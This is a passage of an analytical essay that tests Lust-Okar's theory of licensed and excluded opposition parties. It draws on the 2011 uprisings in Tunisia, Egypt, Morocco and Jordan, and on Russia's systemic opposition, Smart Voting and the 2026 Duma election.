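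Democratic Way is the most informative case because it is a legal party that opposes the regime. It works openly with Justice and Charity even though the state could withdraw its legal recognition. That threat gives the palace little hold over the party because it wins no seats, holds no ministries and wants neither on the king's terms.

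## Did the 2011 uprisings refute the theory?

The uprisings of 2011 did not refute Lust-Okar's theory, but they showed that a revolt can succeed without the groups the theory is about. Most licensed parties in Tunisia, Egypt and Morocco held back from the protests, much as she would expect. In Tunisia and Egypt the president fell anyway, because people who belonged to no party had started protests without the licensed parties.

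### What the theory predicts for a mass revolt

Under the theory, licensed parties in a divided structure should stay out of a large protest once excluded groups seem likely to join it, and should prefer to negotiate. Excluded groups should be more willing to join a protest than to start one. In a unified structure, opponents should protest together until the ruler meets the moderates' demands.

Lust-Okar's theory is about opposition leaders, and most of the people who first took to the streets in 2011 did not follow any. If unaffiliated people protest in large numbers, an excluded group can join them instead of waiting for a licensed party to march, and the licensed party's restraint no longer protects the ruler. The model also doesn't predict whether a ruler survives, so a ruler's fall is not evidence against it.

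The theory is best tested by what parties did while the ruler still looked likely to win. A party's decision to march in the last week of a collapsing regime is weak evidence, because by then the ruler could no longer punish the party.

### Tunisia

The first uprising began in Tunisia in December 2010, after a street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire. Haugbølle and Cavatorta, in *Will the real Tunisian Opposition please stand up?*, find that the opposition parties neither started the protests nor led them. People organized through social media and in the streets, and the parties had to catch up. The national trade union federation did take an active part.

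President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, who banned the Islamist party Ennahda, rewarded licensed parties that supported him. The Movement of Socialist Democrats endorsed his re-election in 1994 and received 10 of the 163 seats in parliament. It endorsed him again in 1999 and received 16 of 182.

Tunisia's opposition made two serious attempts to unite in the 2000s. In 2004 four parties that accepted Ben Ali's rules formed the Democratic Gathering (Rencontre Démocratique) to contest that year's election. They agreed most on their opposition to political Islam. The alliance soon collapsed amid accusations that some leaders were using it to promote themselves. Fear of punishment for working with an excluded group can't explain this failure, because the alliance had no excluded members.

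The October 18 Collective, founded in 2005, did bring a licensed party, the Progressive Democratic Party (PDP), together with two unlicensed ones, Ennahda and the Congress for the Republic. They spent five years working out shared principles, including equality for women and freedom of conscience, and published them in 2010. Other licensed parties refused to take part. Repression forced the Collective to do most of its work in exile, and Haugbølle and Cavatorta argue that its long internal discussions left it unable to recognize how the public mood was changing.

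The Collective did not lead the uprising, and the PDP's leaders did not call for Ben Ali to step down. His police used force against the protesters from the first week, but he fled on January 14, 2011.

Tunisia supports the theory only weakly. Most licensed parties kept away from Ennahda, and the PDP was cautious once the protests began, but the PDP had worked openly with Ennahda for years. Haugbølle and Cavatorta consider divisions of ideology, strategy and personality as important as repression in keeping Ben Ali in power. Some of these divisions were older than the ban. In the 1989 election, Islamists running as independents came second, while the other opposition parties together won no more than 3 percent of the vote. Some secular politicians then wanted Ennahda excluded to avoid being squeezed out, so they were helping to determine which parties were legal as well as responding to the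 restrictions. The theory does not address the uprising itself, which no party began.

### Egypt

Activists from youth movements and Facebook groups called Egypt's first mass protest for January 25, 2011, a public holiday honoring the police. Among the licensed parties, Tagammu refused to take part and the Wafd gave half-hearted support. The Muslim Brotherhood's leaders let members go as individuals but did not commit the organization until January 28, when huge crowds overwhelmed the police.

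Mubarak answered with force and then with concessions. He appointed a vice president, Omar Suleiman, and promised not to run for another term. On February 6 Suleiman held talks with opposition groups that included the Wafd, Tagammu and the Brotherhood, which had earlier refused to negotiate until Mubarak left. Suleiman offered constitutional reform, but the protesters stayed in Tahrir Square. Mubarak resigned on February 11 and the army took power.

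This is close to what the theory predicts for organized groups. The licensed parties hesitated while Mubarak still looked secure, and the Brotherhood joined a protest it had been unwilling to start. Both were also quick to negotiate. The parties' restraint is weak evidence that they were afraid, though, since they had few members to bring out.

The talks also show why dividing the organized opposition helped Mubarak so little. Even if every party taking part had accepted his terms, none could have sent the crowd home. Lust noted the same problem in Yemen, where an opposition coalition negotiated with the president but had little control over the people in the streets.

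She made that point in a 2011 essay on why the uprisings had happened. The essay relies little on her theory of legal status and much more on slow changes that had weakened the rulers. Several presidents were old, and disputes over who would succeed them divided their supporters. Ruling parties had decayed. Economic growth had raised the expectations of educated young people without meeting them. More Egyptians were also protesting outside the party system. Lust cites 19 strikes in 2001 and 122 in 2008.

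Lust's account of Egypt's 2010 parliamentary election connects with the older theory. She argues that losing its seats made the Brotherhood readier to join the protests in January 2011, as one would expect of a group with less to lose. The defeated parties and the Brotherhood also set up a shadow parliament, which she describes as a dress rehearsal for the uprising.

Lust also thought secular Egyptians had become less afraid of Islamists over the previous decade. The two sides had formed more coalitions, and polls showed they held similar views on democracy. One secular activist told her they had come to trust each other, "even—believe it or not—the Brothers". Less fear should mean more cooperation, but the trust did not survive the Brotherhood's time in power.

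### Morocco

Morocco is a better test than Tunisia or Egypt because the king never lost control. Licensed parties there had to choose whether to join the protests while he could still punish them.

The protests began on February 20, 2011, and the movement took its name from that date. Its founders were mostly young, secular and left-leaning, and many belonged to no party. The Moroccan Association for Human Rights gave them meeting rooms and the equipment to film an online appeal. The founders wanted a parliamentary monarchy, in which the king would give up most of his power to an elected government, while protesters in Tunisia and Egypt demanded that their rulers go.

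The licensed groups were divided over the movement. The Unified Socialist Party and Democratic Way supported it. The socialist USFP withdrew its support after the king promised reform. The Islamist PJD stayed out as a party, although its youth group, Baraka, took part at first. Abdelali Hamieddine, a PJD member of parliament, later said that the party preferred to work through institutions. He recalled that its leader, Abdelilah Benkirane, considered the protests a leap into the unknown.

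The PJD still gained from protests that it would not join. According to Matt Buehler's research, the party threatened to bring its members of parliament into the streets if the interior ministry changed the electoral rules against it. Buehler argues that such threats helped the party win the release of one of its prisoners. In the model, the prospect of a joint protest only deters a licensed party, whereas the PJD used that prospect to bargain.

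The unions settled early. Amouzai recounts in *The February 20 Movement in Morocco* that an adviser to the king invited union leaders to his home on February 27, a week after the first march. On April 26 the unions signed an agreement that raised public-sector pay by 600 dirhams a month and increased the minimum wage. A leader of the CDT, the union confederation that had helped call the general strike of 1990, later presented the decision to settle as good citizenship. Middle East Eye reports that one large union hosted the movement's early meetings in Rabat but later padlocked its door. The unions' withdrawal fits the theory, but the pay raise explains it just as well.

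Justice and Charity, the main excluded group, joined at once and marched beside Marxists, feminists and campaigners for the Berber language. By one estimate, it supplied more than half of the marchers in big cities and around 90 percent in small ones. One leftist recalled eating and smoking at meetings during Ramadan in front of the group's members, who did not complain.

King Mohammed VI promised a new constitution on March 9. Voters approved it on July 1 with 98 percent in favor, according to the government. The constitution required him to choose the prime minister from the largest party but left him in charge of security and foreign policy. He also pardoned 148 political prisoners and brought the parliamentary election forward to November.

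### How the Moroccan movement came apart

Badran (2018), in *Demobilization in Morocco*, found that the protests grew after the king's March speech, which does not fit the many accounts that credit his reforms with ending them. On March 20, about 50,000 people marched in Casablanca alone. To find out what ended the protests, Badran interviewed 46 people in 2016 and 2017, nearly all of them activists from the movement's different factions.

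He concluded that reform and limited repression worked together. Each concession persuaded more of the public that change would come without protest, which left the movement with fewer supporters and fewer popular demands. The state's supporters portrayed the movement as a front for Islamist extremists and for leftists hostile to Islam. This led the activists to argue about their public image, especially how visible the Islamists should be.

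These arguments turned into a dispute over aims and tactics. Most independents and the Unified Socialist Party wanted to keep asking for a parliamentary monarchy and to march in central squares. Justice and Charity and Democratic Way wanted to leave open what kind of state should follow, and to take the protests into poor neighborhoods, where the police were harshest. The two allies could also outvote everyone else at the movement's open meetings, and other activists complained that the decisions had already been made elsewhere. By June the movement in Agadir had split in two.

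The PJD won the election on November 25 with 107 of the 395 seats, and Benkirane became prime minister. Several of Badran's interviewees believed that only a PJD victory could have ended the protests, because the public saw the party as clean and it had never governed. One called it the regime's "last card". Justice and Charity left the movement on December 18, and the big marches stopped.

Activists disagree about why it left. Leftists suspected that it wanted to give fellow Islamists a chance in government. Its members denied this and blamed the movement's internal conflicts, but one of its leaders told Badran that it had partly wanted to avoid a fight between Islamists. In its official statement, it complained that others in the movement had limited their demands.

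Badran's interviews are good evidence of what divided the activists, but weaker evidence of what the public thought. He asked activists about public opinion five years after the event, and people whose movement has failed may prefer to believe that the regime outmaneuvered them. Other explanations are plausible. In *Claiming spaces*, Bergh (2018) points to the movement's refusal to elect representatives, which left it unable to change its strategy. Abu Aardvark's *Killing Contention, Sustaining Authoritarianism*, a review of the book that Badran later published, stresses the wars in Libya and Syria, which Moroccans watched with horror.

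The word "limited" may also understate the repression. Amouzai lists several protesters killed by the police, and Josua and Thyen (2025), in a paper for the Deutscher Orientalistentag conference, challenge the idea that Morocco's response was benign.

The theory fits Morocco fairly well. The licensed parties with the most to lose, the PJD and the USFP, stayed out or left early. The reformers grew uneasy as Justice and Charity came to dominate the marches, which resembles the fear of capture in Lust-Okar's account. But the movement did not split along legal lines. Democratic Way, a legally recognized party, sided with Justice and Charity, while independents with no license to protect sided with the reformers. The Unified Socialist Party also marched with an excluded group for months and kept its license. And it was Justice and Charity that eventually quit the protests, though under the theory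 it should have had little to lose by continuing.

### Jordan

In Jordan nearly all the opposition was legal in 2011, so the theory predicts joint and persistent protest. The groups had already acted together the previous November, when both secular and Islamist parties boycotted the parliamentary election, according to openDemocracy. From January 2011, leftists, young people, workers and the Muslim Brotherhood marched for political reform and against corruption. People from southern tribes that had long supported the monarchy protested too.

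King Abdullah II raised subsidies and public salaries and dismissed his prime minister in February. That summer his committees proposed changes to the election law and the constitution. The Islamic Action Front called the constitutional changes inadequate because Jordanians would still not elect their prime minister and the intelligence service would keep its powers. Meeting these demands would have greatly reduced the king's role but left him on the throne.

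The theory offers one reason why the opposition went no further. Legal parties wanted changes that the king could grant, and they had a recognized way to ask for them. *Repression, Response, and Contained Escalation Under "Liberalized" Authoritarianism in Jordan* (2014), based on 57 interviews with reform activists, describes how this worked. Activists treated milder pressure from officials as a chance to talk. When the state used harsher measures, they publicized them through protests and allied groups until the authorities, who cared about their image, eased off and both sides resumed bargaining.

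Jordanians also had reasons for caution unrelated to party law. About half of the population is of Palestinian origin, and many of the other half feared that Palestinians would gain most from a weaker monarchy. In March 2011 royalists attacked a protest camp in Amman that they claimed Palestinians were leading. Boukhars (2011) explains in *The Lesson from Morocco and Jordan* that the attack reminded people of the 1970 civil war between the army and Palestinian militants.

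The opposition did not stay united either. By July a coalition of leftists, workers and young people had stopped marching with the Brotherhood, which they accused of trying to take over the protests and of secretly working with the government. Morocco's leftists made much the same complaint about Islamists, but in Jordan both sides were legal. Badran adds in *Killing Contention* that protests fell quickly in Jordan after the king announced reforms, while in Morocco they tended to rise. The theory implies the reverse for opponents whose demands the ruler has not met. The parties kept up their campaign against the election law into 2012, but on the whole Jordan's experience in 2011 counts against the theory.

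### Monarchy and the army

Tunisia and Egypt had divided structures of contestation, and their presidents fell. Morocco also had a divided structure, but its king survived. So did the king of Jordan, where the rules were more unified. In these four cases, the distinction between monarchies and republics fits the outcomes better than the structure of contestation does.

Boukhars attributes the kings' survival partly to traditional authority and partly to flexibility. A king can dismiss a government and present himself as the leader of reform, whereas a president who runs the ruling party is himself the target. Amouzai doubts that Moroccans were especially devoted to their king and prefers the scholar Gilbert Achcar's argument that people in a hereditary regime cannot remove the ruler without bringing down the state, so they demand his removal only when they are strong enough to risk chaos.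 Either argument could explain why protesters in both Morocco and Jordan asked for a weaker king instead of a republic. The Jordanian protesters' moderation is therefore poor evidence for the effects of legalizing parties, since Moroccans were just as moderate under different rules.

But monarchy did not prevent an uprising in Bahrain, where the king faced enormous protests in February 2011 and kept his throne with the help of his security forces and Saudi troops. Lust suggests that the rulers' ages also mattered. The presidents who met strong opposition earliest had ruled for decades, while the kings of Morocco and Jordan were fairly young.

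The army's loyalty helps to explain what happened in Bahrain, and also in Egypt and Tunisia, where the generals did not save the president. *After the Arab Spring*, a report from the London School of Economics, lists three conditions that decide whether a revolution succeeds. One includes the government's hold over its armed forces. The others are how well the state works and how united and organized its opponents are. The army's choice can explain why Mubarak fell on February 11, but not why Tagammu stayed at home on January 25, when nobody knew what the army would do. Lust-Okar's theory is about choices like Tagammu's. In Morocco and Jordan the protests never grew large enough to test the army's loyalty.

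Kao and Lust (2017) warned that explanations based on armies, institutions and oil leave too little room for what politicians and ordinary people decided to do. The uprisings also weaken the assumption that a ruler is safe if his organized opponents are divided. Haugbølle and Cavatorta point out that Tunisia's opposition was never strong or united, yet Ben Ali still fell. The old divisions mattered more after he had gone. In 2011, as Tunisians prepared to elect an assembly to write a new constitution, Nejib Chebbi, the PDP politician who had helped bring Ennahda into the Collective, was already presenting himself as the candidate against the Islamists.

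## Does Russia's split between systemic and non-systemic opposition work the same way?

Russia's government licenses some opponents and excludes others, as Morocco's king does. Research on Russian protests supports part of Lust-Okar's argument. Licensed parties that received more from the state generally protested less and joined forces with excluded groups less often. But President Vladimir Putin's administration controls its licensed parties much more closely than the Moroccan palace does. It has also driven most of the excluded opposition into prison or exile, so licensed parties now have little reason to fear that outsiders will take over their protests.

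### Who counts as systemic

Russians call the licensed opposition "systemic". For most of Putin's rule it has consisted mainly of the Communist Party, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDPR), which is nationalist despite its name, and A Just Russia, which is social democratic. All three hold seats in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. The Christian Science Monitor's *Communists face rare crackdown in Russia, upending old balance* describes the Communists as the only major party with independent historical roots and most of the others as creations of the Kremlin.

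The non-systemic opposition consists of unregistered groups with no place in state institutions, and their views vary widely. Some activists, such as the former chess champion Garry Kasparov, refused on principle to register a party because they saw registration as an oath of allegiance. Others wanted to register but could not. The best known of these was Alexei Navalny, an anti-corruption campaigner who died in prison in February 2024.

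"Systemic" is narrower than "licensed". Armstrong, Reuter and Robertson (2020), in *Getting the opposition together*, use it for parties that the regime has given some place in its institutions. Yabloko, a small liberal party that opposes the war in Ukraine, has a license but no seats in the Duma, so it is not systemic in that sense.

### From counting members to banning photographs

Russia's party law first separated systemic from non-systemic opposition mainly by size. At one time, a party needed at least 45,000 members to register, far more than most independent groups could recruit. After mass protests in the winter of 2011–12, the government cut the requirement to 500.

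The Free Russia Institute's *Russia over the abyss of authoritarianism* (2022) describes this as a short period of liberalization. Elections for regional governors also returned, but candidates needed signatures from municipal deputies, which kept out nearly everyone from the non-systemic opposition. The lower threshold didn't help Navalny either, because officials refused or canceled the registration of every party his team tried to found.

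A 2021 court ruling that Navalny's organizations were extremist made it dangerous just to have contact with the excluded opposition. In September 2026, police in the Sverdlovsk region detained six Yabloko candidates for displaying "extremist" symbols, according to *A month ago, Russia’s anti-war Yabloko party was disqualified* (2026), a report by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. The evidence was mostly old social media posts with photographs of Navalny or images associated with him. The charges automatically ended the candidates' campaigns.

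These candidates lost their places on the ballot over old pictures, so working with Navalny's team would presumably bring the much heavier penalty that Lust-Okar's model requires.

### What the systemic parties got in return

In 2019 the Carnegie Endowment described the Kremlin's bargain with the three systemic parties. The parties collected the protest vote and gave voters an illusion of choice. The Kremlin could ask them to support important laws, tone down their rhetoric, avoid sensitive issues and withdraw candidates it didn't want. In exchange they received a more or less guaranteed share of the vote and could put their financial backers on their lists. In recent years each had also received one governorship.

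In Lust-Okar's account, licensed parties promise mainly not to cause unrest. The Russian parties promised much more, including to give the Kremlin a say in whom they nominated, and they depended on it for their vote share as well as their legal status.

The Kremlin also has ways of controlling individual deputies. *Corruption and Cooptation in Autocracy*, which analyzes data on all 1,034 people who sat in the Duma from 2007 to 2021, argues that deputies who enrich themselves in office often create compromising information that the regime can use against them if they disobey. Voting with the government then helps protect opposition deputies who make money this way. Such deputies have reason to cooperate even if nobody threatens their party's license.

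### The protests of 2011–12

Russians elected a new Duma on December 4, 2011, and hundreds of reports of fraud came in over the next day. openDemocracy's *Dissecting Russia’s winter of protest, five years on* recounts that several thousand people gathered at the Chistye Prudy metro station in Moscow on the evening of December 5. The movement that followed was called "For Fair Elections". Systemic parties stood to gain from an honest count, but joining the movement meant protesting alongside Navalny and other non-systemic leaders.

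The parties did not all make the same choice, and branches of the same party could behave differently from region to region. In *When do political parties join protests?*, Zavadskaya, Lobanova and Semenov (2017) compared pairs of regional cases and concluded that co-optation influenced whether a party supported the movement or worked against it.

Some deputies who joined the protests were later expelled from the Duma or their party. Gennady Gudkov and his son Dmitry, both Duma deputies from A Just Russia, spoke at the rallies. In September 2012 the Duma expelled Gennady, officially because he had run a business while in office. The following March, A Just Russia expelled both men after they refused to leave the Opposition Coordination Council, on which they sat with Navalny.

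The party's own leaders therefore enforced the line between licensed and excluded opponents. But the Duma acted months after the largest rallies, so these penalties can't explain who took part in December 2011. They are better evidence of the risks later deputies faced.

### Did posts in regional parliaments reduce protest?

Russia is a good place to test the effect of rewards because its regions treated the same parties differently. In some regions the Communists held influential posts in the legislature, while in others the authorities shut them out almost completely.

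Reuter and Robertson (2015), in *Legislatures, Cooptation and Protest in Contemporary Authoritarian Regimes*, combined data on who held leadership posts in 83 Russian regional legislatures with two new datasets on opposition protest. Their findings suggest that giving these posts to opponents helps reduce protest against the regime. They argue that the posts give opposition leaders chances to make money, and that the leaders keep their supporters off the streets in return.

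Dollbaum's *Reducing Protest Through Elite Co-optation?* looked more closely at the 2011–12 protests, using over 1,500 accounts of more than 500 events between December and March. It measured co-optation by the number of committee chairs and deputy speakerships each party held in a region, then compared this with how many protests the party organized, how many its activists attended, and how many activists came in total.

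Where the Communists held more posts, the number of protests they organized changed, but their ordinary members hardly behaved differently. For the LDPR and A Just Russia, posts had some effect on both how many protests the party organized and how many activists came. Dollbaum attributes this difference to Communist activists being more independent of their leaders. The result for the Communists is not very firm, because another analysis using the same measure of posts found no effect on their protests.

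The regional comparisons have two limits as tests of Lust-Okar's theory. Governors may prefer to give posts to party branches that are already docile, in which case the posts would reward restraint without causing it. The three parties were also legal in every region, so comparing regions can show the effect of extra benefits but not the effect of the license. Reuter and Robertson's explanation would apply even in a country with no excluded opposition, because party leaders would hold back to keep a source of income whether or not they worried about who else might join a march.

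### When the two sides protest together

Armstrong and colleagues studied joint mobilization more directly, using detailed records of opposition protests in Putin's Russia. Two groups that both protest a lot will sometimes appear together by chance, so they used a permutation method to distinguish coordination from coincidence. Such methods generally involve reshuffling the records many times to see what chance alone would produce.

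In a hypothetical set of 100 protests, the Communists take part in 30 and non-systemic groups in 40. If each chooses protests independently, both should appear at about 12. If both appear at 25, and randomly reshuffling the records almost never produces so high a number, they are probably coordinating.

Armstrong and colleagues found that systemic parties were most likely to coordinate with non-systemic groups on issues fundamentally important to their own core supporters, and that co-optation reduced coordination. The second finding is among the best quantitative evidence for Lust-Okar's view that parties with more to lose keep away from excluded opponents.

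The first result suggests that a licensed party may lose its own voters if it stays silent while they are angry, which her model leaves out. In the earlier worked example, the party gained and lost nothing by staying at home, so it protested only while the chance that the excluded would join was below 0.4. If it lost supporters worth 2 by staying silent, it would protest until that chance reached 0.8. The parties' restraint should therefore be weakest on the subjects their voters care about most.

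The government's 2018 pension reform seems to have been such a subject for the Communists. Of their 42 Duma deputies, 41 voted against it at second reading, and the party played an important part in organizing mass protests. An economic crisis is likely to raise more issues of this kind, which would make the late withdrawal that Lust-Okar predicts less likely.

### Smart Voting

Navalny's team found a way to use licensed parties without their leaders' agreement. Through its Smart Voting project, in use since 2018, the team named the candidate most likely to beat United Russia, the ruling party, in each district. It asked all of United Russia's opponents to vote for that candidate, regardless of party.

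If United Russia had 40 percent of the vote in a district, a Communist had 25 percent and several other candidates shared the remaining 35 percent, United Russia would win easily. If half of the other candidates' voters switched to the Communist, the Communist would win with 42.5 percent. Many of those voters may dislike Communists, but they only have to agree that they want United Russia to lose.

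In Lust-Okar's model, the licensed party decides whether a joint protest happens, because it can call off the march. Smart Voting didn't need the party's agreement, because a party can't refuse votes, and voters take little risk if the ballot is secret. The project could therefore work despite the fear that keeps licensed leaders away from excluded groups, but only at elections.

In the 2021 Duma election, Smart Voting overwhelmingly recommended Communists. Riddle's *How Russian parties are preparing for the State Duma elections* calls Smart Voting a major factor in the party's success that year, when Communist voters ranged from Stalinists to liberals. The party went from 42 seats to 57. In the Altai region it won 31 percent against United Russia's 33, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Clamps Down on Communists Ahead of State Duma Elections* (2026).

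The Communists' 15 extra seats may not all be due to Smart Voting, because the party had also gained credit with voters by opposing the pension reform. Smart Voting chose candidates who were already strong, so simply comparing them with other opposition candidates would exaggerate its influence. Fraud, however, could hide that influence. RFE/RL's *Seeing Red* describes how Mikhail Lobanov, a Communist-backed candidate, had a significant lead until officials released the online votes.

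### Punishment for the Communists

Even before that election, the authorities detained Communists who openly supported Navalny. In January 2021 Nikolai Bondarenko, a Communist in the Saratov regional parliament, went to a Moscow airport to welcome Navalny back to Russia and then joined the protests over his arrest. The authorities detained Bondarenko and accused him of corruption. Light (2021) reported that police also arrested Yevgeny Stupin, a Communist on Moscow's city council, at a protest on January 31. Observers told Light that the crackdown was exposing a split between the party's traditionally pro-Kremlin leaders and its increasingly radical members.

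The party's leadership announced its own protest for February 23, a patriotic holiday, and called it "constructive and sensible", according to bne IntelliNews' *Navalny protests turn the screws on Russia’s systemic opposition*. Lust-Okar would expect the party to hold a separate march under its control. The case against Bondarenko is less clear evidence, because he had also announced a run against the speaker of the Duma, and the Kremlin could have wanted to stop that campaign whether or not he supported Navalny.

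The Moscow Times (2021) reported that by August the campaign against Navalny's team had spread to the Communist Party. Election officials barred Pavel Grudinin, the party's 2018 presidential candidate, from running. Systemic politicians were finding that following the rules no longer protected them. Carnegie Moscow Center explained that the authorities treated any candidate or party list that caused them problems as disloyal.

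On Lust-Okar's account, a ruler who breaks the bargain like this gives licensed parties less reason to avoid excluded groups. But the Communist leadership became more loyal, possibly because the state had broken up Navalny's organization by then and hardly anyone was left in Russia to ally with.

### War and the 2026 election

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended the informal coalition behind the Communists. The party's leaders supported the war unconditionally. According to Riddle, this drove away many of the protest voters the party had gained in 2021. Some voters nostalgic for the Soviet Union also moved to United Russia.

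The Duma election of September 18–20, 2026, was the first since the invasion. RFE/RL's *Russian Court Rejects Anti-War Party's Appeal Over Election Ban* identifies Yabloko as the only registered party that openly opposed the war. On August 10 the Supreme Court removed Yabloko's national list from the ballot. According to the Russian business magazine Profile, the grounds were that the party's contractors had received foreign money and that copyright had been breached.

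Rodina, a small party that later won one seat, had brought the case. In September the LDPR won a similar suit against Yabloko's list for the Tomsk regional parliament, according to Meduza's *Yabloko’s candidate list removed from ballot in another Russian region* (2026). In Lust-Okar's theory, licensed parties only keep away from excluded groups, but Rodina and the LDPR helped the state exclude a legal competitor.

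The exiled opposition revived Smart Voting for the election. Navalny's widow, Yulia Navalnaya, and another exiled politician, Maxim Katz, put aside a long feud and published a joint list of recommended candidates. They also told voters to choose any party except United Russia in the party-list vote. Yabloko asked its supporters to spoil that ballot instead.

Meduza's *Back United Russia’s strongest challengers or spoil your ballot?* (2026) quotes a speech in which Yabloko's leader, Nikolai Rybakov, attacked the exiles' plan. He said people in power were jailing his colleagues for 11 years, and accused voters who backed the plan of wanting to vote for those same people. Lev Shlosberg, a well-known Yabloko politician, had received an 11-year sentence in August for his antiwar position. "They're abroad, and we're here," Rybakov said. Katz replied that people should ignore the harsh words and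 consider the pressure on politicians inside Russia who call for peace.

Katz's reply fits the theory, since it implies that fear made a licensed politician distance himself from exiles. But Rybakov also had a sincere reason to object, because the exiles were asking opponents of the war to vote for parties that supported it. He blamed them for having done much the same in 2021. Fear of punishment doesn't seem to have made Yabloko timid in general, since it was still campaigning against the war.

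United Russia won a record majority, according to the official results. The table takes final seat counts from Meduza's *United Russia won 349 of 450 seats in Russia’s new State Duma* (2026) and the party-list vote, with 95 percent of ballots counted, from Xinhua's *Russian ruling party wins State Duma election* (2026).

| Party | Party-list vote | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| United Russia | 57.8% | 349 |
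| Communist Party | 13.8% | 37 |
| LDPR | 9.0% | 23 |
| New People | 8.0% | 19 |
| A Just Russia | 5.0% | 17 |
| Rodina | Not reported | 1 |
| Independents | None | 4 |

Before the election the Communists had 57 seats and United Russia 316, according to Zharkov (2025). We can't conclude from the fall in Communist seats that Smart Voting had stopped working. If United Russia really had 58 percent support, its opponents could not have beaten it in a typical district even by uniting, and if officials inflated the figure, we can't infer from the results how people voted. Electoral analysts noted that officials announced the final result before publishing all the records of the count.

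The Kremlin had also weakened the Communists before anyone voted. Meduza's *Gerrymandering a la russe* (2026) reports that authorities in the Altai region arrested a series of Communist politicians and aides between November 2025 and May 2026. Redistricting had already eliminated the district that the local party leader, Maria Prusakova, won in 2021. Ora John Reuter, who studied Russian protests with Robertson, told The Moscow Times that the Kremlin doesn't want any systemic party "to become a focal point for protest votes".

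### How Russia differs from Morocco

Morocco's palace has mostly let licensed parties choose their own candidates and compete for votes, as long as they accept the king. The PJD could win elections without threatening the king's position, but a popular licensed party threatens United Russia directly, as it would have threatened Mubarak's party in Egypt. This may be why the Kremlin punishes systemic parties for electoral success as well as for contact with outsiders.

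Russia and Morocco differ even more in how they treat the excluded opposition. Morocco tolerates Justice and Charity, much as Lust-Okar's theory predicts, and a legal party planning a march has to consider whether the movement's members will come. Navalny's movement could also bring out crowds until 2021, but the Kremlin then dismantled it, and the systemic parties have been no bolder since. So their restraint in 2026 probably comes much more from arrests, prison sentences and the Kremlin's favors than from fear that outsiders would join a protest.

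The excluded opposition has no organization in Russia and has adapted by calling a protest that needs no permit or licensed party. Meduza's *Navalny’s Anti-Corruption Foundation and exiled opposition politician Maxim Katz spent years feuding* (2026) reports that Navalnaya asked voters to arrive at polling stations at noon on September 20 so that opponents of the war could see one another in line. Ilya Yashin, another exile, explained that nobody could be fined or jailed for voting at noon.

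## Is legal status the cause of the division?

Legal status is probably one cause of the division among a ruler's opponents, but nobody has separated its effect from everything else that comes with a license. A ruler who legalizes a party usually also pays it, watches it and arrests fewer of its members. He may have chosen the party because it already disliked the groups he banned. The Russian regional studies can't show the effect of legal status, since every party they compared had a license.

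### Do rulers license parties that already stand apart?

A ruler who wants a quiet opposition has reason to license parties that would have been quiet anyway. Morocco's communists and the Islamists who later formed the PJD both accepted the king's terms before he let them run for office. If such parties were never going to march against him with the excluded movement Justice and Charity, the opposition was already divided before he licensed them.

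A pattern in the Arab Opposition Power Relations dataset, which covers 13 countries from 2005 to 2016, fits this suspicion. The dataset sorts each country's opponents into four types. "Liberal" secularists support including Islamists in politics, while "exclusionary" secularists want to keep them out. "Participatory" Islamists accept democratic rules, while "conditional" Islamists may value democracy only as a route to Islamic law. The dataset scores each type yearly on a seven-point scale that runs from repression, through informal toleration and formal recognition, to a monopoly of power.

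Rulers repressed liberal secularists in 33.3 percent of the observations and exclusionary secularists in 5.1 percent. They repressed participatory Islamists in 28.8 percent and conditional Islamists in 12.1 percent. The groups they repressed most often were therefore the secularists and Islamists who seem best suited to work together.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. The 624 observations cover only 52 groups, most of which kept the same standing for years, so a handful of countries could produce the gap. No group changes type in the dataset during the period, so if a secular party had turned against Islamists in the 1980s because of its license, it would appear as exclusionary from the start.

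The best reply to this objection is that parties also changed their conduct after they were licensed. The PJD ran in about half of the constituencies in the parliamentary elections of 1997 and 2002. After the Casablanca bombings of May 2003, the interior ministry pressed the party to run in fewer places, and it contested less than 18 percent of constituencies in that September's local elections. The ministry would not have needed to press a party that was already as docile as the ministry wanted. Rulers can also choose badly, as Sadat did when he sponsored the Labor Party and later arrested its leaders. So selection can't be the whole explanation, though it could still account for a good part of the difference between licensed and excluded groups.

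### Five rulers, coded by one scholar

Lust-Okar compared only five rulers, and she judged both which structures were divided and how each opposition behaved. Legal oppositions went quiet under two of the five rulers, the same two whose structures she classed as divided. If those oppositions had gone quiet for unrelated reasons, this match would still have occurred one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two rulers out of five.

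The match is weaker if we code Sadat's last years as divided, as his party law suggests. Three of the five structures are then divided, and the opposition under one of them grew bolder. If the two quiet oppositions were placed among the five cases at random, both would fall under divided structures three times in ten. Rulers are not randomly drawn, and her histories of each country contain more evidence than a count of five cases, but the calculation shows roughly how much depends on one disputed case.

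Tolerated groups are also hard to fit into her model. The political scientists Holger Albrecht and Eva Wegner distinguish formal recognition from informal toleration. Sorting groups only into legal and illegal puts Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood of 1987, which had members in parliament, in the same class as a movement whose leaders are all in prison. In the model, both have little to lose, which is why the Brotherhood's caution didn't fit it.

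Lust-Okar saw toleration as one of the informal tools that a divided structure makes useful to a ruler. That explains why he might tolerate a banned group, but not how the group will behave once it has something to protect.

The 13-country dataset gives her coding some independent support. In it, a second scholar classified the PJD as formally recognized before 2011, and Justice and Charity and Egypt's Brotherhood as informally tolerated, which matches her division between insiders and outsiders. But the data begin in 2005, too late to check her coding of Egypt under Sadat or Morocco under Hassan II. The dataset also shows the same mismatch between law and practice, since it lists Tunisia's Ettakatol as repressed even though the party had a license under Ben Ali.

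### Leaders who accept and members who don't

In 2010 thousands of members of Togo's main opposition party, the Union of Forces for Change, joined protests against their leader, Gilchrist Olympio, and some called him a killer on their signs. He had accepted cabinet posts for the party after a presidential election that his supporters considered rigged.

In *Opposition Parties and Authoritarian Control*, Buckles (2017) used the case to argue that political scientists pay too little attention to what happens inside opposition parties. Most treat the opposition as a single actor, and others, including Lust-Okar, divide it into loyal and radical parties. Buckles pointed out that a leader who makes a deal with the ruler may lose the activists who organize the party's protests. The ruler has little reason to make an offer to a party with no activists, but the leader of a party with many may not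 dare to accept one.

To test this, Buckles collected data on opposition parties with seats in parliament in African dictatorships from 1990 to 2014. Outsiders rarely learn about offers that a party turns down, so they usually can't tell whether a party with no ministers refused a post or was never offered one. Buckles therefore used a statistical model that separately predicts the ruler's offer, from factors such as the party's age and size, and the party's answer, from its organization and internal rivalries. Parties with a strong activist base were about 10 percent less likely to accept. Buckles measured that base crudely, by whether a party had a listed headquarters or working contact details. Still, a study of licensing would need to separate the ruler's choice from the party's in this way to deal with reverse causation.

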